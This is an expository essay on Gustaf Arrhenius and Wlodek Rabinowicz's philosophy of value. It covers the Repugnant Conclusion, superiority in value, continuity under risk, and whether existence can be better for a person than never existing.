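# Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz on the Value of Existence and Superiority in Value

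## The Repugnant Conclusion and two ways of avoiding it

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz are Swedish philosophers who have written together on value theory, the study of what makes one thing or state of the world better than another. Arrhenius directs the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. According to the institute's profile page, *Gustaf Arrhenius*, his best-known research is on obligations to future generations and democratic theory. According to the Lund department's page *Wlodek Rabinowicz*, Rabinowicz began studying philosophy in Warsaw, was expelled after the student rebellion of 1968, moved to Uppsala in 1969, and took the chair of practical philosophy at Lund in 1995.

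In their joint papers, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz ask whether one kind of good can be so valuable that no amount of some lesser good makes up for losing it, and whether it can be better or worse for a person to exist than never to exist at all. Both questions matter in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people live, because each suggests a way to avoid what the British philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any population of people with very good lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal.

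### Welfare and rankings

A person's welfare is how good or bad her life is for her. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) leave open what welfare consists of, but mention pleasure, satisfied desires, autonomy, accomplishments and true beliefs among the candidates. A life worth living is one with positive welfare. In the examples below, a life at level 1 is barely worth living.

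"Better for" ranks outcomes with respect to one person's interests, while "better" ranks the outcomes themselves. If an employer gives a bonus to Anna and not to Bo, the outcome is better for Anna and worse for Bo, but neither fact settles whether the outcome itself is better. Much of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's joint work is about how the two rankings are related, especially when some of the people concerned exist in only one of the outcomes.

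In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz assume that the relation "at least as good as" is transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Completeness means that, of any two things, at least one is at least as good as the other. They call completeness problematic and assume it for simplicity, but they are much more committed to transitivity. The American philosopher Larry Temkin has criticised transitivity for many years. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), a reply to one of Temkin's arguments, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call it "a desperate measure" to give up the transitivity of "equally as good as".

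### Deriving the conclusion

Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of welfare in the world. Suppose outcome A contains 1,000 people at welfare 100, and outcome Z contains 200,000 people at welfare 1. The sum is 100,000 in A and 200,000 in Z, so Z is better on this view.

The result does not depend on these particular figures. Let n people live at a high level h, and let m people live at a low but positive level l. The second population has the greater sum whenever m × l > n × h, or equivalently, m > nh/l. Since l is above zero, nh/l is finite, and some m exceeds it. In the example, the two sums are equal when m is 100,000. Lowering l to 0.001 raises that number to 100 million, but any larger m still gives the second population the greater sum.

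Parfit's original wording in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Ryberg reproduces in *Repugnant Conclusion* (2019), concerned populations of at least ten billion. If ten billion people each have welfare 100, it takes more than a trillion lives at welfare 1 to exceed their total welfare. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz drop the minimum and state the claim for any population. They also note that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick knew of the implication long before Parfit made it famous.

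In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) describes two kinds of life that people in Z might have. One contains ecstasies that make its agonies barely worth enduring, and the other is painless and drab. Parfit chooses the drab kind, in which people never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes". Z has the greatest sum of happiness, just as a heap of milk bottles can hold the greatest mass of milk even though each bottle contains a single drop.

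Parfit agrees that the world's resources would never allow a choice between A and Z, but denies that this helps to defend the total view. Someone who believes that only the prevention of suffering matters has to rank the painless destruction of all life on Earth as the best outcome. If that person also thinks the destruction would be very bad, they cannot defend their view by adding that we lack the means to bring it about, because the view still gives the wrong ranking. Parfit also contrasts Z with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who would gain more happiness from any resource than everyone else would lose by giving it up. He sets Nozick's case aside as a test because we cannot imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as ours. We can imagine a life of muzak and potatoes, and then we need only suppose that there are very many such lives. That last step is shakier than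 Parfit allows, because few people's reactions change much between a billion such lives and a trillion, while on the total view the number of lives determines whether Z is better than A.

### Why rejecting the total view is not enough

The clause "other things being equal" sets aside justice, beauty and anything else that might distinguish the two populations. For that reason, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz hold that the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at all, not only for utilitarianism. Not every such theory implies the conclusion, however. The Average Principle, on which it is better if people's lives go better on average, ranks A (average 100) far above Z (average 1). But it also ranks one person at welfare 101 above a billion people at welfare 100, which is also hard to believe.

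Parfit's own argument that the conclusion is hard to escape starts from a comparison called mere addition, and none of its premises is about sums of welfare. Take A again, with 1,000 people at welfare 100. Let A+ contain those same people at the same level, plus another 1,000 at welfare 25, living across an ocean nobody has crossed. The added people's lives are worth living and their existence harms no one, so it is hard to maintain that A+ is worse than A. Let B contain the same 2,000 people as A+, all at welfare 70. Compared with A+, the better-off half have lost 30 each and the worse-off half have gained 45 each. On most people's principles B is better than A+, because the gains are larger than the losses and go to those who had less. But if B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A, yet most people think it is. Parfit calls this clash the Mere Addition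 Paradox.

The two moves can be repeated. Each round doubles the population by adding people at a quarter of the current welfare level, then brings everyone to seven tenths of the level at the start of the round. After thirteen rounds there are 8,192,000 people at a welfare just under 1. If the ranking is complete, "not worse than" amounts to "at least as good as", so by transitivity the huge final population is better than A. Without completeness, a single round still shows that B is not worse than A, but the rounds cannot be chained together, because "not worse than" is not transitive when some outcomes are incomparable.

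Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion therefore has to say where such a chain breaks. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists, among other proposals, discounting the value of future people's welfare, denying that there are lives with positive welfare, giving up the transitivity of "better than", and appealing to further values such as equality and desert. According to the entry, these theories often avoid the conclusion but have counterintuitive implications of their own. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) still report in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that a theory without such implications has proved surprisingly difficult to find. In their joint work, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz closely examine two of the attempts to avoid the conclusion.

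### Denying that poor lives add up

One way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to accept that more welfare is better but hold that some number of lives with very high welfare is better than any number of lives with very low positive welfare. Each additional life with very low positive welfare still makes the population better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this kind of relation superiority in value.

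A quantity can grow forever without passing a fixed point. Let A be worth 100,000, as before, and let k lives at welfare 1 be worth 50,000 × k/(k + 50,000). The first such life adds almost exactly 1. Two hundred thousand of them are worth 40,000, a million are worth about 47,600, and no number of them is worth 50,000. Every life adds something, but A is always worth more. A drawback of this formula is that what a life contributes depends on how many others like it there already are.

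The intuitive support for superiority comes mostly from cases about a single life. Parfit imagines a choice between the Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and the Drab Eternity, an endless life that is always barely worth living, with muzak and potatoes as its only good things. If a year of ecstasy counts 100 and a drab year counts 1, the drab life has the greater total value after ten thousand years. In a passage that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote in *Value Superiority*, Parfit judges that each drab day would have some value for the person living it, but that no amount of this value would be as good for that person as the Century.

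James Griffin, a philosopher of well-being, had a similar case. In it, fifty years at a level that allows satisfying personal relations, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, the appreciation of great beauty and the chance to accomplish something are better than any number of years at a level that allows none of this, where a person has just enough more simple pleasure than pain to carry on. Griffin attributes this to "the suspension of addition". He explicitly rejects the explanation that later years bring less and less, since each may be worth as much as the one before. The formula above, with its shrinking contributions, therefore shows that a superiority view can be consistent, but Griffin would not accept it as an explanation.

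Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think most people find these examples rather persuasive. But the examples concern the years of one life, while the Repugnant Conclusion concerns many people, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that claims about the two cases are logically independent. Someone could hold that trivial pleasures always add up within a life and still deny that trivial lives add up in a population, or the reverse. We also have some reason to expect our reactions to the two cases to differ. A person in the Drab Eternity has to live through all of it, whereas nobody lives through all of Z, where each person has one life of ordinary length, filled with muzak and potatoes. A reader who prefers the Century because endless monotony horrifies them has therefore been given no reason to rank A above Z.

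Mere addition raises a further problem for this way of avoiding the conclusion. If 1,000 lives at welfare 100 are better than any number of lives near welfare 1, one of the thirteen rounds must fail. If we also assume, in the spirit of the view, that adding people with worthwhile lives never makes a population worse, the failure must come at a step where everyone moves to the same level. At that step, a smaller loss to the better off outweighs a larger gain to equally many people who had less. Parfit expects most people to reject what he calls the Elitist view, that the condition of the best off matters most.

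### Denying that creating people benefits them

The other attempt starts from the Person Affecting Restriction, which says that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Many philosophers find this principle evident. The attempt adds the claim that creating a person never makes her better off, since she has no earlier or alternative condition to compare with her life. Jan Narveson, an early writer on population ethics, made this point by saying that a birth increases nobody's happiness.

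If both claims hold and no one in the example lives in both A and Z, then Z is not better than A for any of the 200,000 people in Z, because their alternative was never to exist. It is not better for the 1,000 people in A either, because they do not exist in Z. So Z is better for no one, and by the restriction it cannot be better than A. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) set out this reasoning in a note in *The Value of Existence*. They say there that they are sceptical of it, because they go on to argue that existence can be better for a person than non-existence.

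Both parts are needed. If a life at welfare 1 is better for the person who has it than never existing, then Z is better than A for 200,000 people, so the restriction is satisfied and does not block the Repugnant Conclusion. The superiority view needs no such premise about non-existence, so either attempt could fail without affecting the other.

Even with both parts in place, the result is weaker than most people want. By the same reasoning, A is not better than Z for anyone either, so the restriction also forbids ranking A above Z. The two outcomes are then equally good or incomparable, but the conclusion seemed repugnant because people believed Z would be much worse. The person-affecting argument can support that belief only when the populations overlap. If the 1,000 people in A would also be among the 200,000 in Z, at welfare 1 instead of 100, then Z is worse for them.

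### The papers

Two of the papers have nearly the same title, so their authorship is easy to confuse. Arrhenius alone wrote "Superiority in Value", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2005. "Value Superiority", the Oxford chapter of 2015, is joint and draws on that article and on "Millian Superiorities", a joint paper published in *Utilitas* in 2005. In "Millian Superiorities", Arrhenius and Rabinowicz ask whether a series of slight worsenings can lead from one good to another that is dramatically inferior. The title refers to John Stuart Mill, who held that some pleasures are worth more than any quantity of others. An appendix by John Broome and Rabinowicz extends the distinction between two kinds of superiority from objects to their attributes. "Value and Unacceptable Risk", published in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2005, applies the worry about small steps to gambles and examines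 whether a chance of a small gain can ever compensate for a risk of disaster.

The work on existence came later. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius (2010) first published their answer in *Better to Be Than Not to Be?*, a chapter in a volume honouring the Swedish social scientist Björn Wittrock. A journal version, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012), followed in *Discusiones Filosóficas* under the same title. In both, they warn that making population ethics more person-affecting is not enough to save it from counterintuitive implications. "The Value of Existence" reworks the same argument at greater length and answers more opponents. Like "Value Superiority", it is a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Value Theory*, which Iwao Hirose and Jonas Olson edited.

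## When no amount of one good can outweigh another

Philosophers claimed that some goods are superior to others long before anyone applied the idea to populations. In the eighteenth century, Francis Hutcheson held that exercising virtue for a short time is worth incomparably more than the most lasting sensual pleasure. W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 that probably no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz ask what follows from the structure of such claims, whether they are about pleasures, years or whole lives.

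### Three definitions

Any number of objects can form a whole, which is itself an object. Two objects are of the same type if they are alike in everything that bears on their value, and adding another object of the same type always makes the whole better. For any objects x and y:

- Strong superiority: x is strongly superior to y if and only if one x is better than any number of y's.
- Weak superiority: x is weakly superior to y if and only if there is some number m such that m x's are better than any number of y's.
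- The Archimedean property: for any x and any y with positive value, there is some number k such that k y's are at least as good as x.

Most everyday goods seem to have the Archimedean property. Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen will probably change her mind if the Copenhagen trip becomes long enough. Both kinds of superiority are exceptions. Strong superiority implies weak superiority, with m equal to one, but weak superiority doesn't imply strong superiority. For example, a person might think that one hour of great music is worth less than a lifetime of crosswords, but that a thousand such hours are worth more than any number of crosswords. Griffin called strong superiority "trumping" and weak superiority "discontinuity".

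### Does a large gap need a large step?

Suppose we line up pleasures from the most exquisite to the most trivial, each only slightly worse than the one before. Jesper Ryberg argued that if the first pleasure is superior to the last, some pleasure in the line must be superior to the next one. Since it is hard to believe that a pleasure could be superior to one that is barely worse, he concluded that there are no superior pleasures. Jonathan Riley started from a similar picture but defended Mill. He held that either a higher pleasure equals some finite number of lower ones in value or the difference between them is infinite, and he chose the infinite difference.

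Both arguments assume that value is additive, meaning that the value of a whole is the sum of the values its parts have on their own. If so, enough y's add up to more than any finite value, just as enough lives at welfare 1 add up to more than A. So x can be strongly superior to y only if x is infinitely better. A finite number of finite drops can't add up to an infinite one, so one of the steps must be an infinite drop. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept this reasoning but reject the assumption that value is additive.

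Riley justified the assumption by arguing that if pleasures differ only in intensity and duration, each unit of pleasure contributes as much value as any other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this claim ambiguous. We can credit each of ten equal pleasures with a tenth of the value of the whole they make up, but it does not follow that adding an eleventh would improve things as much as adding a sixth to five.

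### Three objects worth 5, 3 and 2

Their counterexample has three objects, which we can call gold, silver and bronze. One gold is worth 5, one silver 3 and one bronze 2. Each further copy adds half as much value as the one before it, so the total for any number of copies of an object stays below twice the value of the first.

| Object | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
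| Gold | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Silver | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Bronze | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One gold is worth 5 and no number of bronzes reaches 4, so gold is strongly superior to bronze. But gold is not strongly superior to silver, because three silvers are worth 5.25. Silver is not strongly superior to bronze either, because two bronzes are as good as one silver. So Ryberg's claim is false if "superior" means strongly superior.

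Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit that the example is artificial, but they also give a general method for constructing such sequences. It applies whenever x is better than y and weakly but not strongly superior to it. The sequence starts with enough x's to be better than any number of y's, drops one x at a time until one is left, and ends with a single y. With gold and silver, the sequence is two golds (7.5), one gold (5), one silver (3). Two golds are better than any number of silvers, but three golds are better than two, and three silvers are better than one gold. So the first member of the sequence is strongly superior to the last, although no member is strongly superior to the next.

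### Why weak superiority cannot disappear along the way

The table contains weak superiority at every step. Two golds are worth 7.5, more than any number of silvers, and two silvers are worth 4.5, more than any number of bronzes. More generally, if the first member of a finite sequence is weakly superior to the last, some member must be weakly superior to its immediate successor.

The proof needs only three objects x, y and z, with x weakly superior to z. By definition, there is a number m such that m x's are better than any number of z's. Suppose x is not weakly superior to y. Then some number of y's is not worse than m x's. By completeness, that many y's are at least as good as m x's, and by transitivity they are better than any number of z's. So y is weakly superior to z. In a longer sequence whose first member is weakly superior to its last, if the first member is not weakly superior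 to the second, then the second is weakly superior to the last, and we repeat the argument from there. We find a member that is weakly superior to the next one, at the latest when we reach the last two.

The Danish philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen points out in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2007) that weak superiority depends on how total value changes as copies of an object are added, not on how much better one object is than another. Where the totals have limits, as in the table, the object with the higher limit is weakly superior. If the limit is lower at the end of a sequence than at the start, it must fall at some step.

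A weakly superior object may therefore be only slightly better than the object it is superior to. If a tarnished silver is worth 2.99 and each further copy again adds half as much as the one before, any number of them is worth less than 5.98. Nine ordinary silvers are worth about 5.988. A weakly superior object can even be worse than the other object. If an object is worth 2 and each further copy adds four fifths as much as the one before, five copies are worth about 6.7, and no number of ordinary silvers is worth that much.

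### Two ways to respond

Now suppose the objects are lives, with welfare levels running from 100 down to 1 in steps too small for anyone to notice. If some number of lives at 100 is better than any number at 1, then at some point in between there must be two neighbouring levels, perhaps 37.2 and 37.1, where some number of lives at the higher level is better than any number at the lower. Many people will find that incredible. We can give up the claim that the best lives are superior to the worst, or accept that one good can be superior to another that hardly differs from it.

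In "Millian Superiorities", Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report that they "cannot agree" which to prefer. According to Jensen, Rabinowicz is willing to accept weak superiority between near neighbours, while Arrhenius treats the result as an argument against superiority wherever such a sequence exists. By 2015 they jointly held that the answer may vary with the subject. They find it counterintuitive that enough pleasures of one intensity could be better than any number of pleasures just slightly less intense. If welfare consists of a list of objective goods, such as achievement and knowledge, they find it less troubling that small worsenings should lead to a strongly inferior life. They also changed their view of strong superiority, which they called a drastic difference in value in 2005. In 2015 they held that it requires a considerable difference, but not necessarily a radical one.

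Arrhenius also argues for giving up superiority, using the same two moves as the Mere Addition Paradox. Suppose a billion lives at welfare 100 are better than any number at 99.9. If we add many lives at welfare 1 and then move everyone to 99.9, the original billion people lose 0.1 each and the added people gain 98.9 each. If enough lives are added, both moves seem to be improvements, which would make the final population better than the original billion. But everyone in the final population is at 99.9, so this contradicts the supposition.

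Jensen replies that a believer in superiority will deny that the last move is an improvement. The argument leads to a contradiction only if we assume that small losses and large gains count the same way whatever else the population contains. But Jensen grants that the argument makes superiority look implausible here, because the value of extra lives at 99.9 would have to shrink extremely fast. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the second response. The silver example shows that weak superiority between near neighbours is consistent, but it gives no reason to think that the value of good lives behaves like the value of silvers.

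A related debate concerns pains. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, Henrik Andersson applies a mirror image of the theorem to a sequence that runs from two years of torture to a very long-lasting mosquito bite. If enough torture is worse than any number of mosquito bites, then enough of some pain in the sequence must be worse than any amount of the next, milder one. He adds that it may be indeterminate where this break occurs, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. There must still be a break, but the indeterminacy makes it easier to accept.

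Dropping completeness does not help much either. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define x as minimally superior to y if, for some number m, no number of y's is better than m x's. The m x's need not be better than the y's, since the two may be incomparable. Assuming only transitivity, they prove that if the first item in a sequence is minimally superior to the last, some item in the sequence is minimally superior to the next. Someone who denies the Repugnant Conclusion by calling the two populations incomparable still thinks that, for some number of lives at 100, no number of lives at 1 would be better. They must therefore accept that, somewhere between 100 and 1, lives at one level are minimally superior to lives at the next level down.

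### Independence, and what Griffin loses

The gold and bronze example works because the value of a part depends on what else is in the whole. This is ruled out by Independence, the principle that x is at least as good as y if and only if replacing y with x in any whole gives a whole that is at least as good. Weak Independence is only the first half of this principle, that if x is at least as good as y, the replacement never makes a whole worse. Unlike Independence, it allows a part to be improved without making the whole better. Additivity implies Independence, but not the reverse, since Independence lets the amount that each part adds vary as long as the order of the contributions stays the same.

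The table violates even Weak Independence. Three silvers are better than one gold, and two bronzes are as good as one silver. If we could replace each silver with two bronzes without loss, six bronzes would be better than one gold. But six bronzes are worth less than 4. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove the general result that, given Weak Independence, completeness and transitivity, strong superiority between the ends of a sequence requires strong superiority between some neighbours. Under these assumptions, Ryberg's claim is correct even if value is not fully additive.

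Jensen (2008) proved in *Millian Superiorities and the Repugnant Conclusion* that Independence also removes the difference between the two kinds of superiority. Suppose x is weakly but not strongly superior to y. Then some number m of x's is better than any number of y's, while some number k of y's is at least as good as a single x. If we replace the m x's one at a time, each with k y's, then by Independence no replacement makes the whole worse. So mk y's are at least as good as m x's, which contradicts the assumption that m x's are better than any number of y's.

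Each step replaces a part with something at least as good, which Weak Independence already covers. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz stated both principles and reprinted Jensen's proof in their 2015 chapter, but the point went unnoticed for years, until Cato (2026) made it explicit in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*. Under Weak Independence, then, even weak superiority between the ends of a sequence implies strong superiority between two neighbours. Cato suggests dropping completeness, or requiring only that replacing a part with something at least as good never makes the whole worse, but leaves open how much superiority would survive.

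This is a problem for Griffin's way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Griffin wanted enough of a higher good to be better than any amount of a lower one, while a little of the higher good could still be worse than a lot of the lower. He also wanted each unit of the lower good to keep its full value as more were added. If that means value is additive, the proof shows that he cannot have both. In the population case, a single life just above the break would be better than any number of lives just below it.

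Jensen argues that, on this view, a large enough population of people who barely realise one important value, such as an appreciation of beauty, would still be better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives. Jensen finds that rather repugnant too. The lives below the break would also count for so little that one person with more than infinitesimal negative welfare would outweigh all of them, however many there were. If Griffin gives up additivity instead, extra lives at the low level must add less and less value. Jensen can see no reason, if we care about benefiting people, why one of two people at the same level should count for more than the other. Giving up additivity does avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but Griffin had ruled out that option.

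Superiority is more promising when used against Arrhenius's impossibility theorems, which prove that no ranking of populations satisfies certain plausible conditions. In *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, Carlson (2015) objects that the theorems assume welfare is Archimedean, meaning that a finite number of slight steps connects any two welfare levels. If lives instead contain a higher and a lower kind of welfare, and any amount of the higher outweighs any amount of the lower, then ranking populations by total welfare satisfies every condition of the sixth theorem, which Arrhenius considers his strongest.

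### Small chances of disaster

In "Value and Unacceptable Risk", Arrhenius and Rabinowicz examine a similar sequence in which chances take the place of quantities. Larry Temkin had imagined yearly incomes descending from over a million dollars to nothing, one dollar at a time. He argued that four principles about such a sequence are inconsistent:

- Continuity for easy cases: if three outcomes differ only slightly, the middle one is exactly as good as some gamble between the other two.
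- Transitivity of "at least as good as".
- Substitution of equivalents: replacing a prize in a gamble by something equally good leaves the value of the gamble unchanged.
- Discontinuity for the extreme case: no chance of one more dollar, however high, makes up for a risk of losing everything, however small.

Temkin's proof, which could easily lead readers to reject transitivity, was flawed because he assumed what he set out to prove. He assigned a number to every outcome and assumed that the value of a gamble is its expected value, the average of its prizes weighted by their probabilities. Continuity then holds in every case, including the extreme one. For example, if three outcomes are worth 10, 7 and 2, a gamble with a 5/8 chance of 10 and a 3/8 chance of 2 is worth 7.

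Arrhenius and Rabinowicz repair the proof without using such numbers. If five outcomes, a to e, are ranked from best to worst, continuity for easy cases implies that b is as good as some gamble between a and c, c is as good as some gamble between b and d, and d is as good as some gamble between c and e. If we substitute the third gamble for d in the second, and then the result for c in the first, we find that b is as good as a compound gamble that offers a as its best prize and carries some risk of e. If each gamble gives a 90 per cent chance of its better prize, the compound gamble gives a 90 per cent chance of a, 9 per cent of b, 0.9 per cent of c and 0.1 per cent of e. The same method works for a sequence of any length.

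With a million steps, the risk of ruin may be extremely small. If each gamble were a fair coin toss, the risk would be less than one in 10 to the power of 300,000. Our intuitions about such a small risk are unlikely to be reliable, and we take larger ones whenever we cross a street to pick up a bargain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the question is whether someone who refuses the gamble must be unreasonable, and they think the person need not be.

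They also doubt the principle of substitution. A cautious person might regard $1,000 for certain as exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of $3,000. But if she has only a 50 per cent chance of receiving whichever option she picks, she may well prefer the chance of $3,000, since neither choice is safe any more. Rejecting substitution does not avoid the unwelcome conclusion, which still follows if continuity for easy cases also applies to gambles and anything equal in value to a slightly worse thing is itself slightly worse.

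Arrhenius and Rabinowicz therefore reject continuity for easy cases. Somewhere in the sequence, incomes stop being satisfactory. A person whose income is just satisfactory may reasonably refuse any risk of an unsatisfactory one to gain a dollar, even though the possible loss is also only a dollar. We fail to notice this exception because the borderline is vague, so we can never point to a step where the principle definitely fails. The paradox of the heap works in the same way, since removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. This vagueness explains well why the principle is tempting. It is less clear that the exception is reasonable, because someone who refuses a one-in-a-billion risk of losing a single dollar seems to care too much about whether their income counts as satisfactory.

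The repaired proof yields only a compound gamble with several possible prizes, but later work has made the problem harder to avoid. Stefánsson reports in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that Jensen (2012) showed that continuity between neighbours, together with transitivity and an independence principle for gambles, gives continuity for the whole sequence. Stefánsson rejects that independence principle but reaches nearly the same result with a trade-off principle: if the bad prize in a gamble becomes slightly worse, some higher chance of the good prize can make up for the change. Applying this repeatedly, we can lower the bad prize to the worst outcome, so the second-best outcome is as good as a simple gamble between the best and the worst. To avoid this, Stefánsson considers restricting both continuity and the trade-off principle to outcomes above a threshold of catastrophe, which may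 be vague.

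## Whether existing can be better for a person than never existing

The other way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion relies on the claim that creating a person never makes her better off. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject this claim. The existential question, as they call it, is whether it can be better or worse for a person to exist than never to exist.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz ask whether having a life that goes well or badly to some particular degree can be better or worse for someone than never existing. This differs from asking whether being alive is good for us whatever our lives are like, so someone who answers yes can think that a happy life is better for the person than never existing and that a life of agony is worse. The question also differs from whether death is bad for us, since a person who dies has existed.

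Like Narveson, many philosophers think there is nothing to compare. The economist Partha Dasgupta holds that the unborn are not a class of people and that it makes no sense to assign them any level of well-being, even zero. Sigmund Freud made a similar point about an old Jewish joke, in which someone complains that life is so terrible it would be better never to have been born, then adds that hardly one person in a hundred thousand is so lucky. Freud called the joke nonsensical because nothing is good for someone who is never born. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius answer that the joke would be just as nonsensical, and just as funny, if existing could be better for a person than never existing. The joke depends on counting the unborn among the lucky, which this view doesn't require.

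### Broome's argument

Suppose Maria has a good life. The British philosopher John Broome argued in 1999 that living cannot be better for her than never having lived. If it were, then never living would have been worse for her if she had never lived. But in that case "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, break the argument into premises, most of which they trace to the Swedish philosopher Krister Bykvist. Applied to Maria, the important ones are:

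- Converse: if living is better for Maria than never living, then never living is worse for her than living.
- Accessibility: if never living is worse for Maria than living, then it would still have been worse for her if she had never lived.
- Actualism: if Maria had never lived, nothing could have been better or worse for her than anything else.

Given Converse and Accessibility, if living is better for Maria than never living, then never living would have been worse for her even if she had never lived. Actualism rules this out, so living is not better for her. If we swap "better" and "worse", the same argument implies that a life of constant agony cannot be worse for a person than never living. This is harder to believe, because a couple who decide not to conceive a child who would live in agony seem to be acting for the child's sake.

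Some who accept the argument try to soften its conclusion. Bykvist (2007), in *The benefits of coming into existence*, argues that we can benefit people by creating them, but only in the sense that we create things that are good for them. They are not better off than they would otherwise have been, because nothing has value for a person who doesn't exist, "not even neutral value". Parfit also held that causing someone to exist can be good for that person without being better for them than never existing. Broome does without the comparison. As Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve explain, he understands a "life worth living" as a life worth continuing.

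### "Is worse" and "would have been worse"

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept Converse and Actualism but reject Accessibility. They treat "better for" as a relation between two states and a person. Here the states are Maria's having her life and Maria's never existing. These states are abstract, so both exist whichever one is actually the case, much as a plan exists even if nobody carries it out. Maria is a concrete being and exists only if she lives.

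Since Maria does live, she and the two states all exist, and the relation can hold between them. Her life is better for her than never existing, and by Converse, never existing is worse for her than her life. If she had never lived, the two states would still have existed but Maria would not, so the relation could not have held and never existing would not have been worse for her.

Parfit came close to this argument in 1984, when he observed that because a person exists, we can refer to him when describing the alternative in which he never exists. Arrhenius made a similar point in his 1999 dissertation, and Rabinowicz put the argument to Broome and Bykvist at a workshop in Leipzig in 2000. The Danish philosopher Nils Holtug had earlier seemed to deny Converse, suggesting that existence could be better for a person without non-existence being worse for her. In 2010, Rabinowicz and Arrhenius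 objected that this changes the logic of "better" for no reason, and noted that Holtug had since moved to a view like theirs. They left the criticism out of the 2015 chapter. Jens Johansson also argued in 2010 that existing can be better for a person than never existing, though he rejected Holtug's argument for it.

Broome's argument becomes valid if we add a principle that combines Converse and Accessibility. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call it Subjunctive Connection 1: A is better for a person than B only if B would be worse for her than A if B came about. In its place they propose Subjunctive Connection 2, which has two parts:

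- If a person exists in both A and B, then A is better for her than B only if B would be worse for her than A, were B to obtain.
- If she exists in A but not in B, then A can be better for her than B although B would not be worse for her, were B to obtain.

This exception may look ad hoc, and in 2010 Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admitted that it departs from common usage, though they thought that was worth accepting. By 2015 they had an explanation for the usage. We nearly always compare outcomes in which the person exists either way, so we are used to inferring "would be worse" from "is worse" without checking that she would exist. The same inference fails for preferences. Maria may prefer her life to never having existed, and nobody denies this on the ground that she would have had no preferences if she had never existed. Bykvist agrees about preferences but thinks that "better for" is different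 because it is linked to well-being.

The 2015 version also replaces "if and only if" with "only if" in both principles, which avoids a problem with Subjunctive Connection 2. Suppose someone does not exist but would have existed in either A or B, and would have been better off in A. If B had obtained, it would have been worse for him than A. The 2010 wording then implies that A is better for him than B as things are, although he doesn't exist to stand in that relation.

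An ordinary remark such as "It would have been better for Nora never to have existed" doesn't sound absurd, even though it contains "would have been". Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that someone who says this asserts that the relation holds between the two states and Nora, and implies that she does exist. Absurdity arises only if the speaker adds that it would have been better for Nora *if she had never existed*.

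### Zero welfare and no welfare

The remark about Nora comes from the American philosopher Melinda Roberts, who also answers yes, but for a different reason. Roberts holds that Nora has no properties where she does not exist, and that this empty set of properties adds up to zero welfare. On this view, if Nora's actual life has negative welfare, she would have been better off never existing. The legal scholar Matthew Adler tentatively takes a similar view and gives potential people zero utility in outcomes where they do not exist.

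Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this nonsensical, because a person has to exist to have any level of welfare. They add that Roberts seems to contradict herself, since having zero welfare is a property and Nora is supposed to have no properties. Similarly, someone without a bank account has no balance, rather than a balance of zero. Bykvist and Campbell also insist on distinguishing neutral from undefined value in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* (2020), a reply to Ingmar Persson's argument that things can be better or worse for people who never exist.

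According to *Wellbeing without being*, a reply published in *Utilitas*, Neil Feit defends the zero view, holding that a person has zero well-being at every time and in every possible world at which she does not exist. This would explain how death can harm us at particular times after we die and how coming into existence can harm the miserable. But the money comparison applies here too, because the usefulness of assigning zero well-being to someone who doesn't exist doesn't show that she has it.

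Arrhenius and Rabinowicz hold that a life can be better for a person than never existing, even if she has no welfare level when she doesn't exist. An opponent may appeal to what they call the Welfare Level Connection, the principle that A is better for a person than B if and only if she has higher welfare in A than in B. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that this principle lies behind Bykvist's acceptance of Accessibility. They agree that A is always better for her if she has higher welfare in A than in B, but deny that A can be better for her only if she has higher welfare in it.

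### The guardian angel

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain what "better for" could mean without two welfare levels by imagining that each person has a guardian angel who cares only about that person's interests. Outcome A is better for a person than outcome B if and only if her angel would prefer A to B for her sake. If she exists in both outcomes, the angel prefers the one where her welfare is higher. If she exists in only one, the angel prefers that outcome when her welfare in it would be positive and the other when it would be negative.

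They had also considered a benevolent impartial observer. But such an observer looks for what is good overall, which can differ from what is good for the person even when nobody else is involved. Suppose Maria can have either welfare 50 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100. An angel who goes by expected welfare is indifferent, but a prioritarian observer, who gives more weight to welfare at low levels, prefers the certain 50.

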